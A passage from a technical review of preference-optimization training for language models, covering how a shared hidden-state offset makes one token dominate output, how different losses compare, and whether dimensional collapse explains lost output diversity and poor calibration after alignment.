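An offset that accompanies a collapse need not cause it, so Li and colleagues manipulated it in four ways.

They first added one part of the change in the hidden states at a time to the base model's states. Adding $\bar b$ alone made the well the top token at nearly every position of the rejected responses, more often than in the fully trained model. Adding $r_t$ alone rarely did. Changes to the unembedding can't explain the well either, because in models with all weights trained, the new unembedding rows alone made the well the top token at no more than 1.5 percent of positions.

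In another test, they trained with centering, which subtracts the current offset from the hidden states before computing the rejected scores and treats that offset as a constant in the gradient. Pointing the offset at an unrelated token then no longer lowers the rejected scores. In the main Llama-2 setting, the offset kept most of its length but turned away from the vocabulary's rows, and no well appeared.

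The researchers also added the trained offset to an unmodified base model, and the well token then dominated the generated text on every held-out prompt. Random vectors of the same length, and vectors perpendicular to the offset, produced no well. When the researchers removed only the offset's component along the well token's row, the model collapsed onto a different token. The collapse therefore comes from the offset as a whole, not from one particular token.

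Finally, they removed the offset from the collapsed Llama-2 model while it generated text for 60 prompts.

| What they subtracted | Degenerate samples | Log-probability of the chosen response, per token |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | −13.4 |
| The well token's extra logit | 22% | −8.7 |
| Half of the offset | 0% | −4.7 |
| The whole offset | 7% | −5.3 |

The recovered model wrote normal text, but not in the training data's answer format. The collapsed model had never learned that format, so the subtraction could not reveal it.

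Together, these tests are strong evidence that the offset causes the well in this setting. In each of the two main settings, runs with two additional random seeds collapsed onto the same tokens as the original run. The other experiments used one seed each.

### The threshold for one token to take over

Whether the offset produces a well depends on how far it lifts a token compared with how far behind that token started. At position $t$, let $m_t$ be the base model's logit for its top token minus its logit for the potential well. Let $g_t$ be the amount by which the offset raises the well's logit relative to that top token. The dose is their ratio:

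$$D_t=\frac{g_t}{m_t}$$

With only the offset added, the well token overtakes the top token when the dose exceeds one. The median gap for Llama-2 on UltraFeedback was 17.5, so a gain of 10 would leave the well token 1,800 times less likely than the top token, and a gain of 25 would make it 1,800 times more likely. A steady drift can therefore seem harmless for a long time and then ruin the text quickly. In nine closely tracked lineages, the well token went from leading at fewer than 10 percent of rejected positions to leading at most of them within 100 to 300 steps.

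Injecting fractions of the offset confirmed the threshold at a dose of one. Half of the offset raised the dose above one and created a well, while a quarter did not create one. Across 510 training snapshots, the well never led at more than half of the rejected positions while the median dose was below one. But a dose above one doesn't guarantee a well in a trained model, because the residual can counteract it. In Llama-3.2-3B, the token "e" reached a median dose of 2.75 but led at only 29 percent of positions.

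Many of the wells are tokens that hardly ever occur in text. In the adapter runs on the driving data, most had unembedding rows among the longest 1 percent. An offset adds more to the logit of a token with a long row. On UltraFeedback, however, Llama-2 collapsed onto the ordinary token "Conf". The wells typically start 17 to 39 nats below the base model's most likely token, whereas in squeezing the tokens that gain probability are already likely.

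### How far each loss keeps pushing

The same kind of offset grows under DPO without forming a well. Li and colleagues explain this by the loss's demand, which is the margin per token at which its gradient becomes negligible. The gradient of the logistic loss is proportional to $\sigma(-z)$, where $z$ is the scaled margin. At $z=5$ it is about 1 percent of its value at $z=0$, so they treat 5 as the stopping point.

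For per-token ranking with $\beta=0.12$, the average log-probabilities must differ by

$$5/0.12\approx 42\text{ nats per token}$$

SimPO is a popular alternative to DPO that also averages over tokens and has no reference model. *SimPO* (2024) adds a target margin $\gamma$, which the loss subtracts from the scaled difference. With $\beta=2.5$ and $\gamma=1$, its demand is

$$(5+1)/2.5=2.4\text{ nats per token}$$

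DPO sums the log-probabilities over the whole response instead of averaging them. The responses in the UltraFeedback pairs have 182 tokens on average, so with $\beta=0.1$ the demand is only

$$5/(0.1\times182)\approx 0.3\text{ nats per token}$$

The researchers compared the losses by training models on the same UltraFeedback pairs. The models started from Llama-2-7B unless otherwise noted in the table. A budget of 1 means three passes over the data. The last column shows how often the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 scored the trained model's answer higher than the starting model's.

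| Loss | Budget | Demand | Offset length | Dose | Degenerate samples | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 1 | 42 | 84 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with reference model | 1 | 42 | 79 | 1.91 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO | 1 | 2.4 | 114 | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | 3 | 2.4 | 85 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO from an SFT version of Llama-3-8B | 1 | 3.0 | 33 | 0.15 | 1.3% | 63% |
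| SimPO from an SFT version of Llama-3-8B | 3 | 3.0 | 77 | 0.19 | 0% | 34% |
| DPO | 1 | 0.3 | 14 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO | 3 | 0.3 | 44 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

DPO seems to avoid collapse because its loss demands little, rather than because its reference model ties training to a healthy model. Per-token ranking pushes toward 42 nats, far beyond the median gap of 17.5 that a well has to overcome, whereas DPO's push fades at 0.3. Adding a reference model to per-token ranking barely changed the length of the offset or the dose, and the model still collapsed.

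An offset can be long without causing collapse. SimPO's offset at the usual budget was longer than the collapsed model's, but it didn't raise any single token enough for that token to dominate the output.

SimPO also shows that a low demand makes a well less likely but does not rule it out. With all weights trained and three times the budget, its dose exceeded one on both Llama-2 and Llama-3.1, although the demand was only 2.4. This can happen because the push is weak but not zero at a scaled margin of 5, and pairs that the model still ranks wrongly continue to push at full strength.

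### A second kind of damage

At its usual budget, SimPO did not form a well, but Skywork-Reward-V2 scored the base model's answer higher on more than nine in ten prompts. The released probability had spread to many unlikely tokens, and the samples had turned into strings of unrelated words, which measures of repetition can't detect.

The offset does not appear to cause this diffuse damage. When Li and colleagues added only SimPO's offset to the base model, the resulting text had a negative log-likelihood of roughly 0.6 nats per token under the original base model, about the same as the base model's own text. Text from the trained SimPO models had 3.1 to 4.3 nats per token.

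A low demand can't fully explain DPO's good answers either. Per-token ranking with $\beta=10$ has a demand of 0.5, close to DPO's, yet its samples degraded in the same diffuse way as SimPO's. Unlike that run, DPO sums the log-probabilities and uses a reference model. The researchers tested the reference model only at the high demand, where a well formed even with it, so it may still protect against diffuse damage.

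SimPO's poor results from base models are consistent with its reputation, because developers normally apply it after SFT. *SimPO* reports that the method beat its best competitor by 3.6 to 4.8 points on AlpacaEval 2. Li and colleagues also found an improvement at the usual budget when they started from the SimPO developers' SFT model. At three times that budget, or nine passes over the same pairs, the win rate fell to 34 percent without any well, and no token's median dose reached 0.4.

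Nearly all the collapses began from base models, which may limit how far the main result applies. The SFT model's gaps for three candidate wells were at most 22 percent larger than the base model's, so the researchers expect SFT to delay a well rather than prevent it. They have not yet observed a well when starting from the SFT model.

Ranking accuracy did not reveal either kind of damage. Across 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback, the models that ranked unseen responses best tended to write the worst answers, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between ranking accuracy and win rate. Many of these runs share a loss or a starting point, so they aren't independent observations. The offset may be a better warning sign. In seven of nine lineages, the eventual well was among the eight tokens that the offset lifted most before it took over, in one case 1,200 steps before.

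### Penalties on the offset

To prevent wells, Li and colleagues combined centering with one or both of two penalties:

$$\lambda_{\text{norm}}\,\|\bar b\|\qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda_{\text{loud}}\,\kappa\log\sum_v e^{(W\bar b)_v/\kappa}$$

The norm penalty keeps the offset short. The loudness penalty limits how far the offset raises any one token's logit, using a smooth version of the maximum with $\kappa$ setting the smoothness. With only the loudness penalty, the offset in Qwen2.5-7B grew to a length of about 500 but raised no token's logit by more than 5.

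On the driving lists, the method also included a term that directly rewards the chosen response. The researchers tested the method on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, at budgets where the untreated models had already collapsed. None formed a well, and at most about 12 percent of samples were degenerate. The models ordered 94 to 96 percent of unseen pairs correctly, within two percentage points of comparable runs without offset control, where such runs existed. In a further test on Gemma-2-9B, one version of the method lowered accuracy by 3.1 points.

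Methods that only anchor the responses' probabilities were less effective. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that its regularizer keeps the likelihood of chosen responses almost steady under DPO. But when combined with the high-demand ranking loss on Llama-2, the regularizer left 78 percent of the released probability in one well. Using only the term that rewards the chosen response left 71 percent in one well, although just 2 percent of samples were degenerate. With this term, the well can move to positions after the end of the answer, which the term doesn't affect.

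On UltraFeedback, that same term kept the answers good. The full method beat the base model on 65 percent of prompts, and the term alone beat it on 64 percent. Centering with the loudness penalty but without the term beat it on only 17 percent. Offset control can therefore prevent a well and still produce a model that gives poor answers.

The protection also weakened in longer runs. At six times the usual budget, the residual took over the offset's role in the OLMo models and lifted the remaining wells. A penalty on the residual fixed this for OLMo-3, but OLMo-2 began cycling through related words instead. The researchers had tuned the penalty strengths on the driving data, so other datasets might need different values.

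### A moved mean is not a lost dimension

A common shift changes neither the covariance of the hidden states nor the effective rank computed from it. In the example with three tokens, the shift moves the hidden states from (2, −2) and (−2, 2) to (7, 3) and (3, 7). They are as far apart as before, although the model now predicts C from both. Each hidden state still encodes whether A or B should come next, but C's logit is so much larger that A and B both get little probability.

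This is why subtracting the offset could restore normal text. If training had flattened the hidden states onto a few axes, subtracting one vector from all of them could not have restored the lost differences between them. The collapse in *ECHO* comes from a shift in the mean hidden state, although it would look the same to a user as one caused by lost dimensions.

Measures that include the mean can make a shared shift look like collapse. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have a cosine similarity of −1. After both shift by (0, 10), their similarity is 0.98, which might suggest that they have collapsed onto one direction. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires that a measure of how evenly vectors use their dimensions not depend on the mean, and shows that average cosine similarity fails this test. This matters in practice because the entries of GPT-2's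 mean vector ranged from about −32 to 198 on Wikipedia text.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues define effective rank for centred vectors, so a shift shared by all hidden states should not have affected the rise they measured during DPO. *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports a rank collapse under DPO, based largely on the finding that different hidden states move in nearly parallel directions. But if every state moved by the same vector, the displacements would have rank one even though the states themselves kept every dimension. It is cleaner to report the shared shift separately from any change in how the states vary around their mean. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) does this in an experiment that adds a trained vector to one layer's output in a base model. It centres the hidden states with and without the vector before comparing their main directions, and reports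 the movement of the mean separately.

A real training run changes more than the mean. The residual differs between positions, so it can raise or lower the effective rank while the offset grows. The architecture may also link the offset to the effective rank. Llama models rescale each hidden state to a roughly fixed length just before the unembedding. If every state has length 100 and the mean grows from zero to a length of 84, the total variance must fall from 10,000 to about 2,900. The effective rank stays the same if the variance shrinks by the same proportion in every direction, but could rise or fall otherwise.

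Li, Javanmardi and colleagues did not report the effective rank of their models, so it's unknown whether any of the models also lost dimensions. Their method already compares hidden states from two checkpoints, and computing the centred spectrum of those states would show whether dimensions were lost.

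## Does dimensional collapse explain lost output diversity?

Dimensional collapse is probably not the main reason aligned models give less varied answers. Open models lose most of their diversity during SFT and DPO, and effective rank rose during both stages in the best available measurement. The training objective and the training data can also explain much of the loss without any change in rank. Still, no published study appears to report both effective rank and output diversity through SFT and DPO. One finding about reinforcement learning also suggests a change in the network that affects many prompts at once.

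### Diversity lost at each stage

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, whose developers publish a copy after every training stage, to find out where in training diversity disappears. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics and short stories. They then used a separate network to turn each answer into a vector and measured diversity as the average cosine distance between the vectors.

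Olmo 3 comes in three lineages. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and their SFT data came from only two other models. The Instruct models answer directly and were trained on data from a broader mix of sources. The RL-Zero models are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. The table shows each stage's change in diversity as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

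| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT, which had already lost 62 percent of its diversity, so the −38 for Instruct reflects a partial recovery from training on broader data. The median recovery across tasks was 40 percent of what the Think model had lost.

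DPO removed far more diversity from Instruct than from Think, probably because Think had little left. DPO slightly raised diversity on a few mathematics and code tasks. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its diversity but was much less accurate. Its variants solved 50 to 61 percent of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 93 percent for the final Think model.

On story prompts, the Think model's stories became more alike in meaning, even though their vocabulary became more varied. Making the Think models answer without written reasoning didn't restore the diversity.

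Some of the loss was harmless. If a base model gets half its answers wrong in different ways and training corrects them, the answers become more alike, but users lose nothing. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity among correct answers alone, on six tasks with checkable answers. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, 83 percent of the overall drop remained among correct answers. The share was 57 to 64 percent in mathematics. In programming, it was 38 percent on MBPP and less than 10 percent on HumanEval. Most of the drop in mathematics and instruction following therefore still needs an explanation, though less of the drop in code does than the raw figures suggest.

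### The Vendi score as an effective rank

Karouzos and colleagues also report the Vendi score, which estimates how many clearly different answers a set contains. For $n$ answers, let $K$ be the matrix of cosine similarities between their vectors, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$. The score is

$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

The score equals 1 if all $n$ answers are identical and $n$ if every pair has zero similarity. The average score across tasks for 16 answers fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the final models. For stories it fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, although a model acting as judge chose the trained models' stories more than 97 percent of the time.

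The Vendi score is the effective rank of the answers' vectors, computed without subtracting their mean. This is because the matrix $K/n$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the uncentred covariance matrix of these unit-length vectors. Not subtracting the mean matters as much here as it does for hidden states. Suppose all pairs among 16 answers have a similarity of 0.68 before training and 0.88 afterwards, which matches the average distances for the base and Think models. The Vendi score falls from 4.2 to 1.9. But once we subtract the mean, the vectors still vary equally along 15 axes, so the centred effective rank stays at 15 even though the answers are closer together.

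A fair comparison between outputs and hidden states would therefore centre both in the same way and report the total variance. It would also need to use vectors from the language model itself. A Vendi score of 1.8 describes a separate network's representations of the finished answers, and the language model could still be using thousands of dimensions to write those answers.

### How a lost dimension could narrow the answers

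All 16 samples for a prompt start from the same hidden state at the end of the prompt. They differ only because the program draws tokens at random from the distribution this state produces. If training made the hidden states of different prompts alike, we would mainly expect the answers to different prompts to become alike. The answers to each prompt could still vary, just as the collapsed PPO agents chose their actions almost at random.

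However, losing a dimension can prevent a model from making two options both more likely than a third. Suppose a story can begin with "Anna", "Omar" or "The", and the unembedding rows are (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). From the hidden state (0, 3), the model gives each name a probability of 49 percent and "The" 2 percent. Now suppose training fixes the second coordinate at zero. The model can still make one name likely. For example, the hidden state (3, 0) gives "Omar" 95 percent, but it gives "Anna" only 0.2 percent. No value of the first coordinate makes both names more likely than "The".

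This mechanism depends on where the coordinate gets stuck. If it stayed at 3 for every prompt, the dimension would still be lost, but both names would remain available. Because a hidden state has thousands of entries, a collapse would also have to be severe, or affect the directions that diversity depends on, to reduce output diversity.

### Sharpened preferences

The optimal policy in RLHF and DPO multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ (see the first section). At $\beta=0.1$, a 60:40 preference therefore multiplies the odds of the majority's answer by about 58. The table gives the optimal probability of that answer when both answers are equally likely under the reference model.

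| Annotators who prefer A | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell note in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. They add that many preferences are nearly evenly split, such as the choice between two synonyms, and that sharpening removes this harmless variety too.

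Related theory is consistent with this. Karouzos and colleagues cite GX-Chen and colleagues for the result that reinforcement learning with the usual penalty (a KL divergence from the reference model) has a target distribution with a single peak. They cite Xiao and colleagues for the term "preference collapse", in which the penalty amplifies a majority preference until the minority's answer nearly disappears. The formula for the optimal policy makes both results plausible. At $\beta=0.1$, a reward gap of only 0.5 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by $e^5$, or about 148. If two answers earn the same reward, their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model, so the rarer answer doesn't become more common relative to the other.

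Sharpening doesn't always reduce diversity. If the reference model were 100 times as likely to produce B as A, the factor of 58 would raise A's probability from 1 percent to 37 percent. This may be why DPO occasionally raised diversity in Olmo 3.

The formula also describes an optimum that training may never reach. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning uses no KL penalty, which corresponds to $\beta=0$, so at the optimum the model would produce only the highest-scoring responses. Yet RL-Zero kept 93 percent of the base model's diversity. Many correct answers earn the same reward, and training probably stopped long before the model ceased producing lower-scoring responses. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

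### Typical text, narrow data and feedback loops

Annotators may also prefer typical text. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, cite Zhang and colleagues for this bias and expect DPO to inherit it from preference data. Even a weak bias can reduce output diversity. Suppose two answers are equally good, the reference model gives them probabilities of 80 and 20 percent, and the reward includes a bonus of 0.1 times the log-probability under the reference model. Annotators would choose the typical answer only 53 percent of the time. But with $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy is proportional to the square of the reference probabilities, which raises the typical answer's probability from 80 to 94 percent.

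Narrow SFT data is the simplest explanation, and it fits the largest single drop in Olmo 3. SFT trains a model to reproduce its examples, so a model that learns from two similar teachers will write like them, even without rejected responses or a contrastive loss. The partial recovery in Instruct supports this explanation, because the same training method restored some diversity when the data came from more sources. But the Instruct data also differ in other ways, such as including tool use and leaving out the reasoning traces, so the number of sources may not be the only cause.

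Repeated rounds of preference training can add to the loss, because developers often collect new pairs from the current model. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse this for identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO. In the notation used here, IPO's optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(i)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)\,e^{w_i/\beta}$$

where $w_i$ is the rate at which response $i$ wins against responses from the sampling distribution. Suppose A beats B 60 percent of the time and both nearly always beat C, A in 97 percent of comparisons and B in 95 percent. If 90 percent of the sampled responses are C and the rest are split evenly between A and B, A and B have almost the same win rate. With $\beta=0.05$ and equal reference probabilities, A is then chosen over B about 64 percent of the time. If the model has improved and samples only A and B, the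 win rates are 55 and 45 percent, and the figure rises to 88 percent.

Chen and colleagues prove that, for preferences with a suitable structure, sampling better responses more often always widens such gaps. Over many rounds, the policy can collapse onto extreme solutions, though they identify settings in which it stays stable. For some objectives, the sampling distribution makes no difference if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Replacing the reference model after each round also widens the gaps, even in ordinary RLHF. At $\beta=1$, one round leaves a 60:40 preference at 60:40, but ten rounds with these replacements multiply the initial odds by $1.5^{10}$, the same as one round at $\beta=0.1$.

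### A loss that spreads between questions

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning made a model's final answers less varied even on questions it had not solved. None of the calculations so far explains this. If no answer to a question earns a reward, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the same for every answer, and the optimal policy for that question is the reference model. The paper concludes that the model concentrates on a few answers to the questions it has solved, and this loss of diversity transfers to the unsolved questions.

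A loss of diversity can only spread from one question to another through something the questions share, most likely the network's weights. The cause could be a lost dimension, since every question uses the same hidden-state space. It could also be a general increase in the size of the logits, which would sharpen every distribution without changing the rank. Karouzos and colleagues also found that a model with low diversity on one task tends to have low diversity on all tasks, which fits either explanation. The spread between questions is the best reason to keep looking for a common cause inside the network, though the evidence for this spread comes from reinforcement learning and not from DPO.

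### Rank and diversity at the same stages

If lost dimensions caused the loss of diversity, effective rank should fall at the stages where diversity falls. Li and colleagues found that effective rank rose during SFT and DPO in Tülu 3.1 and fell during RLVR. Diversity in the Olmo models followed nearly the opposite pattern.

Khoriaty and colleagues made a second set of measurements, on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They gave a separate base model ten answers to the same prompt, one after another. If the answers resemble each other, the earlier ones make the last one easy to predict. Their diversity score is the number of bits per byte needed to predict the last answer, multiplied by a coherence factor that stops random text from counting as diverse. With a coherence of 0.5, the score is 0.4 if the last answer still takes 0.8 bits per byte, and 0.1 if the earlier answers reduce that to 0.2.

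On 150 general instructions, the average diversity score was 0.481 for the base model, 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after RLVR. The order was the same on a set of 39 prompts chosen to invite varied answers. The table's diversity columns are again percentages of the base model's score.

| Stage | Effective rank, Tülu 3.1 | Diversity, Olmo 3 Think | Diversity, Olmo 3 Instruct | Diversity, OLMo 2 |
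|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Rose | −62 | −38 | −32 |
| DPO | Rose | −4 | −23 | −9 |
| RLVR | Fell | +4 | −5 | −1 |

RLVR was the only training stage in which Tülu's effective rank fell, but it changed output diversity less than any other stage in OLMo 2 and very little in Olmo 3. This is some evidence against the collapse explanation. However, the rank and diversity results come from different models, and effective rank may have changed differently in the Olmo models.

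The diversity columns use two different measures, so their values aren't directly comparable. In OLMo 2, some of the drop at SFT may come from the prompt format, because the base model received the bare prompt and the later checkpoints received it inside a chat template. Karouzos and colleagues cite evidence that such templates reduce diversity by themselves.

### Studies of the same checkpoints

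A stronger test would measure dimensional collapse and output diversity in the same series of checkpoints. *Capsule Lens* (2026) observes that almost all comparisons of SFT and reinforcement learning examine outputs rather than the representation space. Li and colleagues come close for RLVR, where effective rank and pass@256 fell together, but they have no comparable measure of output diversity for SFT and DPO.

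In *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to covering the earlier stages. They fine-tuned models with 1 to 7 billion parameters in several rounds and measured the centred effective rank on the same 12,000 texts after each round. They report the following results for one model family, with effective rank as a fraction of the available dimensions. The last column gives the score after a small, fixed amount of further training on a new task.

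| Checkpoint | Effective rank | Score on the current task | Score on a future task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.74 | 54.2 | 71.0 |
| General SFT | 0.71 | 62.8 | 69.4 |
| Mathematics SFT | 0.66 | 67.5 | 66.8 |
| Code SFT | 0.63 | 66.9 | 64.9 |
| Safety SFT | 0.58 | 70.1 | 60.7 |

Taken at face value, the figures contradict the rise in rank during Tülu's SFT stage and suggest that lost dimensions make later learning harder. The table doesn't cover output diversity or preference training. Liu and colleagues do describe sampling completions to study diversity, and they end another training sequence with a DPO-style stage. They say that preference optimization makes hidden states point in more similar directions, but this does not by itself mean that rank falls.

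The study's figures are somewhat suspect, starting with its surprisingly high effective ranks. If the eigenvalues of a 1,536-dimensional hidden state declined in proportion to $1/k$, the normalized effective rank would be about 0.15, so 0.74 requires a much more even spectrum. According to the text, the score on the current task rises at every stage, but in the table it falls from 67.5 to 66.9 after training on code. Other passages describe the evidence the study would need rather than what it found. I would give this study little weight against the Tülu measurements until someone repeats it.

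### Is the variety still in the model?

If training had erased the distinctions between possible answers, asking the model for a different answer shouldn't produce one. Dierking and colleagues distinguish default collapse, in which a model gives one kind of answer unless told otherwise, from loss of steerability, in which it can no longer give the other kind even on request.

They trained Llama-3.1, Gemma-4 and GPT-4.1 mini on everyday dilemmas with two possible actions, each expressing one side of a cultural value such as individualism or collectivism. For each of six values, they trained one copy toward each side. Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first epoch. Steerability declined more gradually. Some checkpoints that no longer picked the other side's answer in a multiple-choice question could still argue for that side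 in their own words, but further training weakened this ability too. DPO and RLHF also reduced both answer diversity and steerability, and a weaker penalty for diverging from the base model made steerability worse.

A sharpened distribution explains default collapse well, since the unwanted answer can be rare by default and still be available on request. A model that loses steerability has trouble giving that answer even on request. The failure of recognition behind this loss, mentioned in the first section, is what we would expect if training had flattened the direction that separates the two sides.

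The information was probably not permanently erased, however, because the damage was quick to repair. At the end of SFT, Llama-3.1's steerability and recognition were both near zero. Fine-tuning on recognition alone raised both above 90 percent on new questions after a small number of updates. It seems unlikely that so little training taught the model a set of cultural values from scratch. The recognition and steering prompts were worded similarly, though, so part of the gain may come from practice with the format. A simple classifier trained on hidden states from before the repair could test whether the two sides were still separate.

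After the repair, the model could again tell the two sides apart and argue for either on request, but its default barely changed, and it still took the trained side when nobody specified one. So at least in this setting, a narrow default can persist without the recognition failure that might have indicated a lost direction. The training was deliberately one-sided, whereas ordinary chat models learn from many objectives at once.

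### Changing the objective

If sharpening is the cause, weakening it should restore diversity. Slocum and colleagues tested this with soft preference learning (SPL). The usual KL penalty does two jobs with one coefficient, keeping the policy close to the reference model and keeping it spread out. SPL gives the second job its own coefficient, $\alpha$, and leaves $\beta$ for the first. The loss for a preference pair becomes

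$$-\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

When $\alpha=\beta$, this is DPO. In general, the optimal policy is the DPO optimum raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$ and renormalized. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, the exponent is one half, so odds of 58 to 1 become 7.6 to 1, and the probability of the majority's answer drops from 98 to 88 percent.

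Raising the sampling temperature of an ordinary DPO model also flattens its distribution, but it does so at every token, which quickly produces nonsense in long answers. If a higher temperature raises the chance of a nonsensical token from 0.01 to 0.5 percent, the chance that a 200-token answer contains at least one rises from 2 to 63 percent. SPL flattens the distribution over whole answers, so a fluent answer remains more likely than a garbled version of it.

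Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and compared 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They paired each of three diversity measures with each of three quality measures. SPL gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine pairings, and beat every sampling method they tried in six of them. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* also reports better calibration with SPL, which the next section covers.

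The extra variety helped on hard problems. On the hardest GSM8K questions, SPL solved 10 percent more than DPO when both had 128 attempts, and it needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. DPO did best on easy and medium questions, because concentrating on the most likely approach usually works there.

These results support sharpening as a cause, since only the objective changed and the preference data stayed the same. They don't fully rule out a role for the hidden states, because a larger $\alpha$ also makes the loss fade at a smaller difference between the two responses' log-probabilities. The network may therefore change less overall, including in its representations.

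### Changing the pairs

Diverse preference optimization (DivPO) keeps the DPO loss but changes which responses it is applied to. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) sample many responses to a prompt and score them with a reward model. Ordinary DPO would use the best response as the chosen one and the worst as the rejected one. DivPO instead chooses the most unusual of the high-scoring responses and rejects the most common of the low-scoring ones. A threshold sets how far below the top score a response can fall and still count as high-scoring.

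In one test, researchers had each model invent 10,000 people, giving each person a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. They measured the share of distinct values, averaged over the three attributes. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named more than a tenth of its people Astrid. In the online versions of training, the model produced new training pairs as it learned.

| Training | Distinct values, DPO | Distinct values, DivPO |
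|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 24.1% | 24.1% |
| Fixed pairs | 20.4% | 45.7% |
| Online pairs | 8.5% | 54.1% |

The reward model's quality scores hardly differed between DPO and DivPO. Online training worsened DPO's loss of diversity, as expected from the theory of feedback loops, but it increased DivPO's gain in diversity. The task used a single prompt, which makes both collapse and recovery easier than in ordinary chat.

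In a second task, models wrote five keywords for a story with a given title, and were tested on 1,000 held-out titles. DivPO produced 74.6 percent more distinct words than DPO, but its quality score was 6.4 percent lower. Lanchantin and colleagues could trade some of this variety for quality by tightening the threshold.

DivPO mainly supports the explanation based on training data. It is also the clearest evidence against blaming the contrastive form of the loss, because it compares chosen and rejected responses with the same formula as the standard method. Training with that formula made the invented people more alike when it used the usual pairs, but more varied than before training when it used DivPO's pairs.

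## Does dimensional collapse explain poor calibration after alignment?

No published study appears to report both effective rank and calibration for the same preference-trained models, so nobody has directly tested whether dimensional collapse explains poor calibration. The indirect evidence is mostly against it. Preference losses can make output probabilities far too extreme while the hidden states keep every dimension, and reward models give higher scores to answers that state high confidence. Lost dimensions could still contribute to one part of the damage, the models' weaker ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

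### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and average the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its size. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the usual formula:

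$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 90 percent confidence, and 45 of them (75 percent) are right. It gives the other 40 with 60 percent confidence, and 24 of them (60 percent) are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 in the first bin and zero in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

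ECE depends partly on the number of bins used to calculate it. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) report that the same OLMo 2 model on the same test had an ECE of 0.156 with 10 bins and 0.137 with 14. A low ECE also doesn't make a model useful. When they trained a Llama model only to reduce its calibration error, its ECE fell to 0.0002, but its accuracy fell to 25 percent, the same as guessing among four options.

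Studies measure confidence in three ways. For multiple-choice questions, most take the model's probabilities for the letters A to D and rescale them to add up to one. Other studies ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a number. For free-form answers, researchers can sample many responses, group those with the same meaning and use each group's share as the confidence. If 12 of 16 samples name Canberra as Australia's capital, the confidence in Canberra is 75 percent. By this last measure, a loss of output diversity is also a rise in confidence, which is harmful only if accuracy doesn't rise with it.

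### Calibration before and after alignment

Xiao and colleagues credit OpenAI with first observing the problem in 2023, when it reported that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after RLHF. They tested four open models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions and found expected calibration errors (ECEs) from 0.142 to 0.201, mostly because of overconfidence.

These figures don't isolate the effect of preference training. The paper lists Vicuna-7B as an RLHF model, but its appendix describes the model as Llama 2 fine-tuned on conversations shared by users. That is SFT, yet the model's ECE was 0.142. The download link for the Tülu model leads to the finished Tülu 3 release, so RLVR may have contributed as well as DPO.

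Comparisons within one lineage are more informative. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared a Mistral-7B base model with its SFT version and a version trained further with DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The paper measured confidence by the meaning of the answers and found that even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated when they answered without written reasoning.

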